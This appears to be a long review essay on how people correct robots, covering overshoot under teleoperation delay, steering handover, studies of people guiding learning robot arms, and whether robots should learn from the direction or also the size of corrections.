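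Researchers who measure how delay affects accuracy sometimes have to stop people from waiting. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, which used a path-following task with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, the researchers set a pace and a time limit because participants in early trials had begun to move and pause. Beech and colleagues told their students to be both quick and accurate because people in an earlier pilot test had avoided overshoot by moving very slowly. These experiments put people under time pressure, so they probably overstate how often people overshoot when they can take their time.

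### Remote vehicles and surgical robots

Recent vehicle experiments use shorter delays, like those a network connection might cause. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly but still strayed further from the route. For both speed and accuracy, the first significant change between neighbouring delays came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The study measured accuracy as the average distance from the route, so the errors could include turning too late or cutting a corner as well as overshooting.

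Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*, compared driving a real car from inside with driving it remotely, with a video delay of about 120 milliseconds. Remote drivers turned the wheel further when weaving between cones and reversed its direction more often, as they would if they repeatedly overshot. They also drove more slowly and followed the lane less accurately. But they watched monitors and could not feel the car move, so the delay may not have caused all of these changes.

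*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a clearer failure. An operator drove at 1.2 metres a second on a banked road, with a 500-millisecond delay and no computer assistance, and the inner wheel crossed the lane border by 15 centimetres. At that speed, the vehicle travels 60 centimetres during the delay.

Making the robot move less for the same hand movement can reduce overshoot in remote surgery. If the robot moves 4 centimetres for every 10 that the hand moves, a scaling factor of 0.4, a hand that keeps going for an extra half second causes only 40 per cent as much overshoot as it would at the same speed with a factor of 1. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, tested this with ten people with no experience of remote surgery, who clicked on targets with a mouse at delays of up to 0.75 seconds.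 The researchers measured overshoot by adding up every movement away from the target centre, then combined this with the average distance from the centre. With any of the delays, the combined error was lower at scaling factors of 0.4 and below than at a factor of 1. The best factor varied from person to person but generally fell as the delay grew.

The results were less clear on a real surgical robot. Lim and colleagues had people transfer small objects between pegs with a delay of either 0.2 or 0.5 seconds. They measured overshoot by the force on the pegboard and the robot's arms, which is imperfect because people have to touch the pegs even when they don't overshoot. Larger scaling factors led to more force. The longer delay had no significant effect on force but made people slower, so they may have been avoiding overshoot by taking more time.

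*Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* similarly supports scaling, as 16 of its 17 participants had their lowest error rate with one of the scaled methods. It also cites reports of overshoot and oscillation in surgical tasks at delays of only 50 milliseconds.

### Taking over from an automated car

Drivers can also overshoot without a delay if the car responds differently from when they last steered it. Suppose someone hands over control at 50 kilometres an hour and takes it back at 100. If the tyres don't slip, the same turn of the wheel moves the car about four times as far sideways in the same time. A driver who steers by habit will go too far, at least until she sees the car move and corrects it.

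A team led by Holly Russell at Stanford tested how 22 drivers on a track responded to a change in steering ratio, which determines how far the road wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel (Kubota, 2016). The researchers changed the ratio to imitate a change in speed. According to *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), drivers then needed a significant period of adjustment before they steered as they had before. They needed no such period when the researchers changed the force required to turn the wheel.

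The car later drove the participants back to the start, and the researchers restored the original ratio. Drivers who had got used to the changed ratio then turned the wheel too little for the lane change, according to Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU), where co-author Ilana Nisky works. They had presumably learned to make smaller turns with a more sensitive wheel. If so, their first turns with that wheel would have been too large. Nisky says people have to learn through experience how to move after such a change, even if they know about it.

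Overshoot from an unexpectedly sensitive wheel grows and shrinks with the intended correction, unlike overshoot caused by delay. If the wheel is twice as sensitive as the driver expects, a turn meant to move the car 1 metre moves it about 2, and one meant to move it 10 centimetres moves it about 20. The Stanford experiment covered only one kind of handover, and in *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016), Harbott, one of the researchers, cautions that designers will need to test their own methods in detail.

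### Why an ordinary reach tends to fall short

When people reach for a cup, they see their hand without delay and know how their arm will respond. *The type 1 submovement conundrum* describes such a reach as a fast first movement that covers most of the distance, followed by slower corrections guided by the senses. *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information* reports that most studies find that people stop short of the target, although some find that they overshoot.

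One likely reason people stop short is that reversing the arm after going too far takes more time and energy than continuing in the same direction. *Energy minimization within target-directed aiming* describes an experiment in which people aimed up or down at large and small targets. They fell further short when aiming at small targets and when aiming down, where correcting an overshoot means lifting the arm against gravity.

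Even people who aim perfectly will sometimes overshoot, because their movements vary. *Target of initial sub-movement in multi-component arm-reaching strategy* explains that faster movements tend to be less accurate because stronger signals to the muscles are noisier. Suppose a person's reaches vary around the point she aims at with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and each centimetre of overshoot takes twice as much effort to correct as a centimetre of undershoot. She minimises her average effort by aiming 0.43 centimetres short, and she then goes past the target one time in three. People can therefore fall short on average and still overshoot often, particularly with a mouse, which is easy to reverse.

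By the same calculation, overshooting can be the better choice. If the cup is next to a laptop and each centimetre too close is four times as bad as each centimetre too far away, she should aim 0.84 centimetres beyond the distance she wants. An overshoot that looks clumsy might therefore be sensible caution.

How people reach for a visible target also poorly predicts how they move by feel. In *Wrist Proprioception*, 24 people judged their wrist position from body sense alone and showed a strong tendency to overshoot in some conditions. Someone steering a robot with a joystick may similarly rely on body sense, because she is looking at the robot instead of her hand.

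### What practice removes

Practice reduces overshoot from a constant delay, but people may remain slower. In Beech and colleagues' experiment, overshoots per 15 movements fell by about 0.09 with each block of practice, or nearly 3 over all 32 blocks. The students improved at about the same rate whether the delay was constant or varied around the same average. They also sped up, but they averaged only 12 to 13 centimetres a second over the whole period with the delay, compared with 20 before it.

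Overshoot may not disappear completely, even with practice. In *Neglect-Like Effects on Drawing Symmetry Induced by Adaptation*, 20 people reached too far when they first saw their movements with a delay. Practice reduced the error, but they still reached further than they had without the delay. The Stanford results, however, suggest that drivers with an unfamiliar steering ratio return to their usual steering after enough attempts. Practice should also reduce undershoot in ordinary reaching, though not to zero. If the person in the earlier example halved the variation in her reaches, she would need to aim only about 0.2 centimetres short.

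When the delay ends, people who have adapted to it make the opposite error. Beech and colleagues' students had learned to stop before they saw the cursor arrive, so without the delay they stopped too early. They went past the target in 4.2 of 15 movements, compared with 6.5 before the delay. The direction of this after-effect can depend on whether people see their movements. In *Energy exchanges at contact events guide sensorimotor integration*, people who had played pong with delayed vision afterwards reached too far. Beech and colleagues note that other researchers have found overshoot after a delay when people could not see their movements.

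This makes it risky to compensate for overshoot by dividing a person's corrections by a fixed number. If she has adapted to a slow connection and it suddenly improves, she may undershoot, and the robot will shrink corrections that are already too small.

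## How do people correct a robot that is learning from them?

A person who corrects a learning robot has to fix its current movement, and may also want to teach it for later attempts. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* describes an experiment in which 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. The arm offered little resistance, and when the person let go, it continued to the nearest hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay. The robot was actually following a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

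For half the participants the robot was reliable, and its planned path led to the correct hole in 75 per cent of attempts. For the others this figure was only 25 per cent. Half of the planned failures headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes altogether. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's path showed where it was going. Predictable paths were short and efficient. Legible paths exaggerated their direction early so that an observer could quickly guess the hole, and illegible paths headed for other holes first.

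### When people step in

| | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections in the analysis, out of 1,920 attempts | 1,411 | 539 |
| Share of path left when people stepped in, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Share of path left when people stepped in, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Share of good plans that people corrected anyway | 2% | 10% |

People corrected the robot about as often as it was going to fail. They stepped in earlier when it was reliable, unless its path was illegible. The researchers had expected people to trust a reliable robot and wait longer. They now suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and give an unreliable one the benefit of the doubt.

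Part of the difference may come from the mix of corrections. Roughly a quarter of the corrections to the reliable robot were unnecessary, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the unreliable one. Someone who worries about a good plan can step in at any moment, whereas a near miss only becomes visible at the end. The statistical tests also treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which the paper acknowledges may make the differences look more certain than they are.

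Another of the paper's findings is probably reversed. The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the unreliable robot's planned failures, but only 2.8 per cent of the reliable robot's. The unreliable robot planned 48 failures in 64 attempts per person, so 11.3 per cent is about 5.4 uncorrected failures. These would make up at least 8.5 per cent of the attempts a person left uncorrected, but the paper gives that share as 4.1 per cent. The numbers are consistent if the labels of these two measures were swapped. In that case, people missed 4.1 per cent of the unreliable robot's failures and 7.1 per cent of the reliable robot's, as the researchers originally predicted.

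This matters for a program that treats silence as approval. With the labels exchanged, about 3 per cent of the reliable robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 11 per cent of the unreliable robot's, so silence was better evidence of success when the robot was reliable. The paper, however, advises designers to trust silence less when the robot is reliable.

The robot also followed a script, so teaching never improved it. People's corrections might change over time if the robot did learn. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, found that people tend to spend more time teaching robots that make errors. If individual pushes also last longer, a program that adds up force over time will record larger corrections for the same error from someone whose robot has made more errors in the past.

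### Effort is a poor guide to precision

The experiment recorded people's effort, but the paper does not report whether they pushed harder or further in some conditions than in others. It uses effort to test an assumption behind methods like Losey and colleagues', that people trade effort against precision. Effort is the torque the person applied, added up over the whole correction, so pushing twice as long counts the same as pushing twice as hard. Precision is how close the gripper's position and rotation were to the correct ones when the person let go.

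More effort went with more precision in all six combinations of reliability and path, and the paper cites this as support for the assumption. But the correlations were weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.18. Even at the strongest correlation, effort accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in precision, with both measured by rank. By a standard test, only two of the six correlations differ clearly from zero, both for the unreliable robot.

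The paper also highlights the unreliable robot with legible motion, where the correlation was significantly weaker than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). That difference would not be significant if the paper's correction for multiple tests were applied to all 11 comparisons it lists.

Distance also complicates the comparison. A person who catches the arm early and guides it a long way does more work than one who nudges it at the last moment, whether or not she places the shape more carefully. The data therefore do not rule out a trade-off for corrections of equal length, but they suggest that a robot should not assume a forceful correction is precise.

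### The same wish, early and late

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied a larger dataset from this experiment, with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections. Many people waited until the robot had almost finished. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used only corrections from the first 90 per cent of the planned movement, which left 876. About three quarters of the corrections therefore seem to have come in the last tenth of the movement.

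The size and direction of a correction can depend on when a person steps in, even if what she wants stays the same. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a shape straight towards a red hole, but she wants it in the blue hole 6 centimetres to the left. If she steps in at the last moment, she moves the gripper 6 centimetres sideways. If she steps in 20 centimetres earlier and guides it all the way, she moves it about 21 centimetres, mostly forwards. The second correction is more than three times as long and points 73 degrees away from the first. A program can avoid treating them as different requests by comparing where the shape ended up with where the robot had planned to put it. That difference is 6 centimetres to the left in both cases.

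Wang and colleagues asked whether the moment of stepping in could help a robot guess the right hole before the correction is over. Their program takes the place where the person grips the arm and the velocity at which she starts to move it, and predicts from these where she will let go. A second model estimates how likely she would have been to step in at that moment if a given position were the goal. The program combines the two:

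$$P(g) \;\propto\; P(t\mid g)^{0.8}\,P(c\mid g)^{0.2}.$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $t$ is when the person stepped in and $c$ is the predicted release point. The exponents, which Wang and colleagues chose by trial, give timing more weight. If timing favours the blue hole by three to one and the start of the push favours the red hole by the same odds, the combined odds favour blue by about 1.9 to one.

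For corrections in the first 90 per cent of the movement, combining the push with its timing identified the goal more accurately than using either alone. When Wang and colleagues also included corrections from the final 10 per cent, the combination was less accurate than the push alone. By then the person is usually gripping the arm close to the right hole, so the timing adds little information.

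People seem to decide when to step in more by how the arm moves than by how far it still has to go. Wang and colleagues' timing model mostly became more accurate when they removed the distance to the goal, and less accurate when they removed measures of whether the arm was taking an efficient route or heading straight for the goal. The history of the movement also matters. Wang found that a model could predict when the person would step in, to within about a second on average, by assuming that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until then.

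Timing did not help once the program knew where people had let go, because they usually let go very close to the right hole. This is some evidence that people do not generally overcorrect, since these people believed they were teaching and the robot arm, which followed their hands, would have let them go too far. But the holes gave them a visible target, and going well past one could have spoiled the attempt. Someone who wants a robot to carry a cup of coffee further from a laptop has no such target.

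### Why a push may be harder than it needs to be

People may not realise how hard they are pushing. In laboratory tests, people who try to match a force that a machine has just applied to their finger usually press harder than the machine did. The usual explanation is that the brain discounts sensations that the body's own movements produce. If a push feels only two thirds as strong as it is, a person who means to apply 10 newtons will apply 15.

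These tests involved fingers pressing on fingers, and it is less clear how much the effect matters for robots. People teaching an arm by hand often press too hard on the gripper's fingers, but a firm grip could explain that as easily as a misjudged force. When the arm yields, as in the hole experiment, the person can watch the gripper and stop when it reaches the right place, however much force that takes. Misjudging force should matter most when the arm is stiff and the program learns from the force itself.

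People may also exaggerate their corrections. Adults showing an action to a young child often use larger and clearer movements than usual, a style researchers call motionese, and a person might do the same for a robot that seems slow to understand. The hole experiment cannot show whether people did this, because everyone believed the robot was learning and there was no comparison group. If they did exaggerate, it had little effect on where they let go.

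They could still have exaggerated on the way there. A robot arm does this when it moves legibly, swinging further left than it needs to in order to show that it is heading for the left of two holes. A person who guides the arm along such a path makes her goal clearer to an observer, but her movement starts out pointing to the left of the hole. A program that records only this early direction would learn the exaggeration too, so ignoring the size of a correction does not always remove the exaggeration.

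The third cause, an arm that is awkward to move with, has better support from experiments with robots. People naturally slow down where a path curves tightly and speed up where it straightens. When they hold an arm that follows a different pattern, they exert extra force on it even while trying to move with it, though practice with feedback can reduce this extra force. They still exert some force when the arm's speed follows the human pattern, and feedback does not lower that force further.

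A force sensor can register a push when the person wants no change. This also affects learning from direction alone. If the unintended push is 2 newtons and the program ignores only pushes below 1 newton, it will record a "slower" or "faster" correction that the person didn't mean. Raising the threshold to 3 newtons would fix this but also discard gentle corrections.

The arm's control program also affects how much force a correction takes. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) describes a controller that shapes the robot's response to suit how people move and sense their own bodies. In a test with 16 people, it significantly reduced the physical effort of guiding the arm. A robot that learned from force could therefore infer, after a controller update, that the same person cared less about the same things.

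### How often is the direction wrong?

All of this would favour directional learning if people reliably pushed the right way. A cutting-plane search needs each correction to be within 90 degrees of the best direction, which is a generous limit. If people's directional errors in a plane are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, about one correction in 370 exceeds that limit. With a standard deviation of 60 degrees, one in seven or eight does, which is far too many for a search that cannot undo a wrong cut.

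Neither the original hole experiment nor Wang and colleagues' later analysis reports how many degrees off people were or how far past the hole they went, so these studies can't show whether people make larger errors in direction or in size.

One way to compare errors in the length and direction of a correction is by the distance that remains afterwards. A correction in exactly the right direction that goes 40 per cent too far leaves the gripper off by 40 per cent of the original error. So does a correction of exactly the right length that is 23 degrees off course. An overshoot of 100 per cent leaves the same distance as a direction error of 60 degrees.

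Wang and colleagues' data allow such a comparison because they include where each person took hold of the gripper, where she let go and where the hole was. If the hole is 10 centimetres straight ahead of the gripper and she moves it 11 centimetres ahead and 2 to the left, her correction is 12 per cent too long and about 10 degrees off.

For this kind of correction, I expect the two errors to be similar in size because both come from the same misplaced release point.

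A correction that starts 20 centimetres from its target and misses by a centimetre is off by at most 3 degrees in direction or 5 per cent in length. If it starts 3 centimetres away, the same miss can put it off by 19 degrees or 33 per cent. Late corrections, the most common kind in this experiment, would then be unreliable in both direction and length.

People can also give a wrong direction by accidentally twisting the gripper as they move it sideways, as in the mug example. In the hole experiment, the robot kept the rotation the gripper had when the person let go, so any accidental twist carried over into the placement. The precision score averages this twist with the error in position, so it can't be used to tell how often people turned the gripper unintentionally.

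People who correct a robot with a joystick, keys or speech can also confuse their own point of view with the robot's. If a person faces the robot, her left is its right. When she gives a direction from her viewpoint and the program interprets it from the robot's, the horizontal part of the correction is off by the angle between the two viewpoints. An otherwise perfect correction is still valid if that angle is 60 degrees. If she is face to face with the robot, her horizontal corrections will send the arm in the opposite direction, but "up" and "down" will still work.

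Guiding the arm by hand avoids this problem, since the gripper goes where the hand goes. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-guiding, a joystick and hand gestures with eight participants. Hand-guiding had the highest success rate in the tasks that depended more on orientation and contact, while the joystick did best at picking up a peg. This may be because people find rotations hard to express with a joystick, but we can't tell from success rates alone whether they moved the robot in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

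Unnecessary corrections may be the most common source of wrong directions when the robot is reliable. Suppose the arm is correctly heading for the blue hole, but the person thinks it is going to the red one on the right. She pushes it left, sees her mistake and guides it to the blue hole. The paper on the hole experiment describes such corrections as fairly harmless because they still end in the right place. That is true for a program that learns from the end point, which is perhaps 2 millimetres from where the robot would have put the shape anyway. But a program that keeps only the initial direction learns to go further left, and one that keeps only the direction of the 2-millimetre difference gives it as much weight as a 6-centimetre correction.

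## Does learning from direction alone win in direct comparisons?

In the direct comparisons so far, robots that learned only from the direction of a correction did better than robots that also used its size. But the two kinds of robot differed in other ways, so it isn't clear that ignoring size was the reason. The main evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who tested their cutting-plane method against a size-based program, first on a simulated pendulum and then with 17 people.

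### Three sizes on a pendulum

The rival program used the same method to update its weights as Bajcsy and colleagues and Jain and colleagues, so larger corrections changed the weights more. Jin and colleagues simulated a teacher that always corrected in the right direction and with the same force, which they set to one of three sizes.

| Size of every correction | What happened to the rival program |
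|---|---|
| 0.00125 | Learned fastest, but its motion suddenly got much worse after about 30 corrections |
| 0.001 | Reached the desired motion, with different weights from the teacher's |
| 0.0008 | Stayed stable but learned slowly |

The cutting-plane method found the right weights and the right motion in all three cases. The largest correction size is only 1.56 times the smallest, so Jin and colleagues conclude that size-based methods are sensitive to correction size and that people would find it hard to choose a good size.

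However, the size of the corrections gave the rival program no useful information. The teacher pushed exactly as hard near the goal as at the start, so every correction amounted to a plus or minus sign times a constant. Both programs therefore learned from direction alone, one with a cutting-plane search and the other with a step that never shrank.

The constant also scaled the weight updates, as the learning rate does. For small corrections, the change in the weights is roughly proportional to the size of the correction times the learning rate, which Jin and colleagues fixed at 0.0002. Raising the size from 0.0008 to 0.00125 should therefore have about the same effect as raising the learning rate to 0.00031. The simulation shows that a fixed step can be too long, which would also be true if the designer had chosen its length.

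A smaller problem is that the simulated teacher corrected the pendulum at random moments, which differed for each size, so some of the difference between the three cases may be luck. The paper also prints the rival method's update with a plus sign, which is right for maximizing a score but wrong for minimizing a cost, where it would push the weights away from the true ones. This is probably a misprint, since the rival method did reach the desired motion.

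### Seventeen people and two games

In the user study, volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college used a keyboard to correct two simulated robots. A two-jointed arm had to get around an obstacle, and a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) had to fly through a gate and land. Neither robot had information about where the obstacle or gate was. After one practice round, each person did five rounds of each task with each method. The order varied, and participants didn't know which method they were using. A round failed if the arm still couldn't do its task after 20 corrections, or the quadrotor after 15.

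| | Direction only | With size | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: success rate | 97.65% | 80% | 0.031 |
| Quadrotor: success rate | 94% | 82% | 0.032 |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 | below 0.0001 |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 | below 0.0001 |
| Arm: early wasted rounds per person | 0 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Quadrotor: early wasted rounds per person | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

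Early wasted rounds are those a person lost before starting to succeed consistently. The quadrotor result was not statistically significant and comes from only four lost rounds. The reported average and spread imply that one person lost two of them and two people lost one each. After the games, 10 of the 17 participants said the robot seemed much smarter with the direction-only method.

The difference in the number of corrections is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on success rates is weaker. The reported statistics match a test for two separate groups, but every participant used both methods, so a paired test would have been more suitable. For the quadrotor's success rate, the averages and spreads in the paper give a t-score of about 2.0, not the reported 2.24. This puts the p-value just above 0.05, though a paired test could raise or lower it.

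The success rate also partly measures speed, because every failure meant running out of corrections. With the size-based method, successful quadrotor rounds took an average of 12.2 corrections, and the limit was 15. Some of the failed rounds might have succeeded with a few more corrections.

With the arm, the size-based method failed in 17 of 85 rounds, and these failures were concentrated in a few people. The spread of the scores implies that at least eight of the 17 participants never failed with it. Fourteen of the failures came early, so most people who had trouble seem to have got over it with practice. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that choosing a good size takes practice. The quadrotor results fit that view less well, since only four of roughly 15 failures came early.

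### What else differed between the methods

Jin and colleagues attribute the extra corrections to people pushing too far, but they inferred this from the results and did not measure how often it happened. At least three other features of the study could have produced the same results.

One difference between the two programs is the update rule. In a round that the paper describes in detail, a single key press moved one of the arm's weights from 0 to −1.5, within an allowed range of −3 to 3, and the arm succeeded after three presses. The cutting-plane method takes such large steps at the start because it jumps to the middle of the remaining region, however long the press lasted. The rival program's step size depended on its learning rate, which the paper gives for the pendulum but not for the games. If that rate was low, the rival would have needed many corrections even from someone who chose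 the size of each one perfectly.

The keyboard is another problem, because a key press has no force. The program instead measured how long the person held the key and set the size of the correction to

$$u = \min(2\,\delta t,\; 1),$$

where $\delta t$ is the length of the press. If this is in seconds, a tap of a tenth of a second gives a correction of 0.2, and anything longer than half a second gives 1. A person who tapped the keys quickly would have been making corrections that were too small, and the robot would have learned slowly, as the pendulum did with the smallest size. Jin and colleagues do not report how long people held the keys, so the extra corrections could have come from pushing too little as easily as from pushing too far.

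Participants also didn't know which program was running. This prevented their expectations from biasing the result, but it meant they couldn't know whether holding a key longer would make a difference, which it did with only one of the two methods. They had five rounds to work this out, and the early wasted rounds may partly be due to that learning.

The study is still good evidence that the cutting-plane method as a whole works better than this rival method for beginners using a keyboard, and a designer could reasonably rely on it to choose between the two. The study does not show whether the rival method would have done better if it had ignored the size of the corrections.

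### Later comparisons

Xie and colleagues, whose team included Jin, later reported an even larger gap in their own pendulum test, with about 12 corrections against 240 for a rival program that also received only signs. The rival's learning rate probably explains much of the gap. It used Adam, a standard training method that rescales its steps so that each weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.02. The search started with both weights at −2, and the true values were 0.6 and 1. If the rival started from the same point and took one step per correction, its second weight had to move by 3, which would take about 150 steps even with perfect information about the size of each correction. The rival's best run out of 50 needed more than 160 corrections.

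No independent team appears to have repeated either comparison in 2025 or 2026. Recent studies of corrections mostly compare other things. *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) compares full takeovers with corrections that shift the robot's motion and then fade. Wang ranks each corrected motion above the one it replaced, and compares learning from these rankings with learning from when the person stepped in.

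Li and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because CLIC can learn from both absolute corrections and relative ones, which have no size. But CLIC interprets the two kinds differently, and people give them in different ways, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size.

### A fairer test

To find out whether size helps, a researcher could take one update rule and run it in three versions:

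- **Size kept:** the program uses each correction as the person gave it.
- **Size removed:** the program scales every correction to the same length.
- **Size clipped:** the program shortens corrections above a limit and leaves the rest alone.

The example below shows how the versions could differ. The robot's plan starts 12 centimetres from where the person wants it, and the program moves the plan by half of each correction. The person always pushes 40 per cent too far. In the last column, she is also startled on her second push and shoves the arm 50 centimetres. The fixed length and the clipping limit are both 10 centimetres, and a negative error means the plan has gone past the goal.

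| Version | Error after 1, 2, 3 and 4 corrections (cm) | Same, with one startled shove (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Size kept | 3.6, 1.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.6, −21.4, −6.4, −1.9 |
| Size removed | 7, 2, −3, 2 | 7, 2, −3, 2 |
| Size clipped | 7, 2.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 7, 2, 0.6, 0.2 |

Learning from the size of a correction as well as its direction works best when a person overshoots consistently, and worst after a startled shove. The result of a real test would therefore depend on how people overshoot, so the test needs human participants, not just a simulated teacher whose errors are chosen in advance.

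The direction-only version could also do better with a shorter fixed step, which would bring it closer to the goal but take more corrections. Each version should therefore use its own best learning rate, chosen in advance with different participants. Otherwise the test could just compare step lengths, as the pendulum simulations did.

A fourth version could shuffle the sizes, giving each correction the size of another correction by the same person. The average step would stay about the same, but size would no longer be related to the error. If the robot learned just as well with shuffled sizes as with real ones, the sizes contained no useful information. A cutting-plane version could show how much of Jin and colleagues' result came from the search method.

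The robot should have a joystick or force sensor that records the size of each correction, and participants should know that size matters. Each participant should use every version, in random order. Before correcting the robot, participants should mark where they want it to go, so that overshoot can be measured directly. Ngui and colleagues note that most existing systems for learning from physical corrections take the robot's displacement as the feedback, so these systems would need only a small change to run without size.

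### What happens with ratings

Researchers have run similar tests with other kinds of feedback. In *scale feedback*, a person watches two motions and uses a slider to show how much better one is, instead of picking one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compares the slider with plain choices in a driving simulation with ten features, and assumes the same kind of noise in both. When the program picked the most informative questions, the match between the learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with plain choices.

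*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports a similar result with people. After ten questions, a program that had learned from slider positions predicted a person's later answers better than one that had learned from choices. But the later answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the program trained on them.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, asked 90 online workers to watch a robot arm trying to press a button and rate each of its movements. Half could answer only "good" or "bad", and the others gave a score from 0 to 10. Each person rated 200 three-second clips. The researchers made the second hundred clips identical to the first, without telling the workers, to see how consistent their ratings were.

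| Feedback | Same answer both times | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that every answer is equally likely. Scores look much less consistent than good-or-bad answers if they have to match exactly, but about as consistent if they can differ by two points. Even with that allowance, random scores would match less often than random good-or-bad answers, so the scores were noisy but did contain information. Giving scores also took people hardly any longer, since both groups spent about 30 minutes on the whole task.

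Yu and colleagues then trained a separate robot program on each person's answers, always with the same learning method, and tested each program ten times on the real robot. They used the scores in several ways, so this part of the study resembles the fair test above. One version used the raw scores minus 5. Another counted scores above 5 as good and the rest as bad. A third, called STEADY, sorted each person's scores into a good group and a bad group and gave more weight to scores that clearly belonged to their group.

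| Training data | Average reward compared with good-or-bad answers |
|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by STEADY | 4.22 higher |
| Scores reduced to good or bad at 5 | 0.77 lower |
| Raw scores | 0.90 lower |

Reducing the raw scores to good or bad made almost no difference, so their unadjusted size added almost nothing. Adjusting the scores to each person helped a lot (rewards could range from −50 to 14). However, STEADY changed both the weight of each score and the line between good and bad. Yu and colleagues did not test the new line without the weights, so the improvement may not have come from the size of the scores.

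These results may not carry over to corrections. A rating doesn't indicate which way the robot should move, so reducing it to good or bad leaves much less information than reducing a push to its direction. Exaggeration also has a different effect, because giving a good movement 10 instead of the intended 8 makes the robot too confident in that movement, while a push that goes too far can give it the wrong target.

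The workers were also rating recordings, so their answers never changed what the robot did next. Someone correcting a robot sees it respond and may push harder if it responds too little or too late. The size of the next correction then depends partly on how the program used the last one, and ratings of recordings can't reproduce that effect.

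## What is lost without size, and can a system use it without trusting it?

Ignoring the size of corrections costs a robot information when people judge distances well, and protects it when they don't. Statistics offers a way to measure both effects. Suppose a person corrects a cup's clearance from a laptop several times, and each push ends at a slightly different place. A program that uses sizes can take the average of these end points. A program that uses only signs can look for the clearance that has as many end points above it as below it, which is the median. If $x_i$ is the end point of push $i$, the average and the median are the values of $m$ that solve

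$$\sum_i (x_i - m) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(x_i - m) = 0.$$

The second equation is the first with the size of each error removed.

### How much information is in the size?

After $n$ pushes, the average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single push. For large $n$, the median's variance is $1/(4f^2n)$, where $f$ is the density of end points at the true value. If the errors are normally distributed, *Smoothed Quantile Estimation via Interpolation to the Mean* (2025) gives the median's variance as $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times the average's. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) states this as an efficiency of $2/\pi$, about 64 per cent. The program that uses signs then needs 157 pushes to match the other program's precision after 100. With five pushes, the median's efficiency is a little higher, at about 70 per cent.

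Signs can do better than full values when very large errors are more common. *Robustness and Efficiency of Rosenbaum's Rank-based Estimator in Randomized Trials* (2021) compares another estimator with the average and the median. The last three rows below come from dividing the paper's figures.

| Distribution of errors | Efficiency of signs relative to full values |
|---|---|
| Normal | 64% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 96% |
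| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 162% |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with long tails) | 200% |

With 3 degrees of freedom, about one error in 160 is more than four standard deviations from the centre, compared with one in 16,000 for the normal distribution. These occasional large errors are enough that using the sizes makes the average worse on balance.

Suppose a person wants a clearance of 15 centimetres and her pushes end at 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17. The average and the median are both 15. If she is startled on the fourth push and it ends at 51 instead of 16, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 15, as it would even if the push had ended at 500.

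Neither program can remove an error that all the pushes share. If every push starts from the same plan and goes 5 centimetres too far, the average and the median are both 5 centimetres too high. The robot can avoid this by moving its plan after each correction, because the person will say "less" once the cup is past 15 centimetres. If the first step is the right length and the $n$th step is proportional to $1/n$, one answer of "more" or "less" to each plan can eventually locate the target as precisely as the median does.

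### When is a sign most informative?

The 64 per cent figure applies to a sign the person gives when the robot is already at the target. The table shows what happens at other distances, using the earlier example of a person who judges the cup's position with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The last column compares the information in one sign with that in a full value, assuming the full value's error is the same at every distance.

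| Distance from target | Wrong signs | Information in a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 2 cm | 2% | 13% |
| 1 cm | 16% | 44% |
| 0.5 cm | 31% | 58% |
| 0 cm | – | 64% |

When the cup is 3 centimetres from the target, the sign is almost always right, but she would give the same answer at 5 or 10 centimetres, so it barely helps locate the target. Near the target she is often wrong, but the share of "more" answers changes quickly as the cup moves, so a program that counts many answers can find the point where half of them are "more".

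At half a centimetre from the target, a majority vote needs 17 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of giving the right direction, while averaging full values needs 11.

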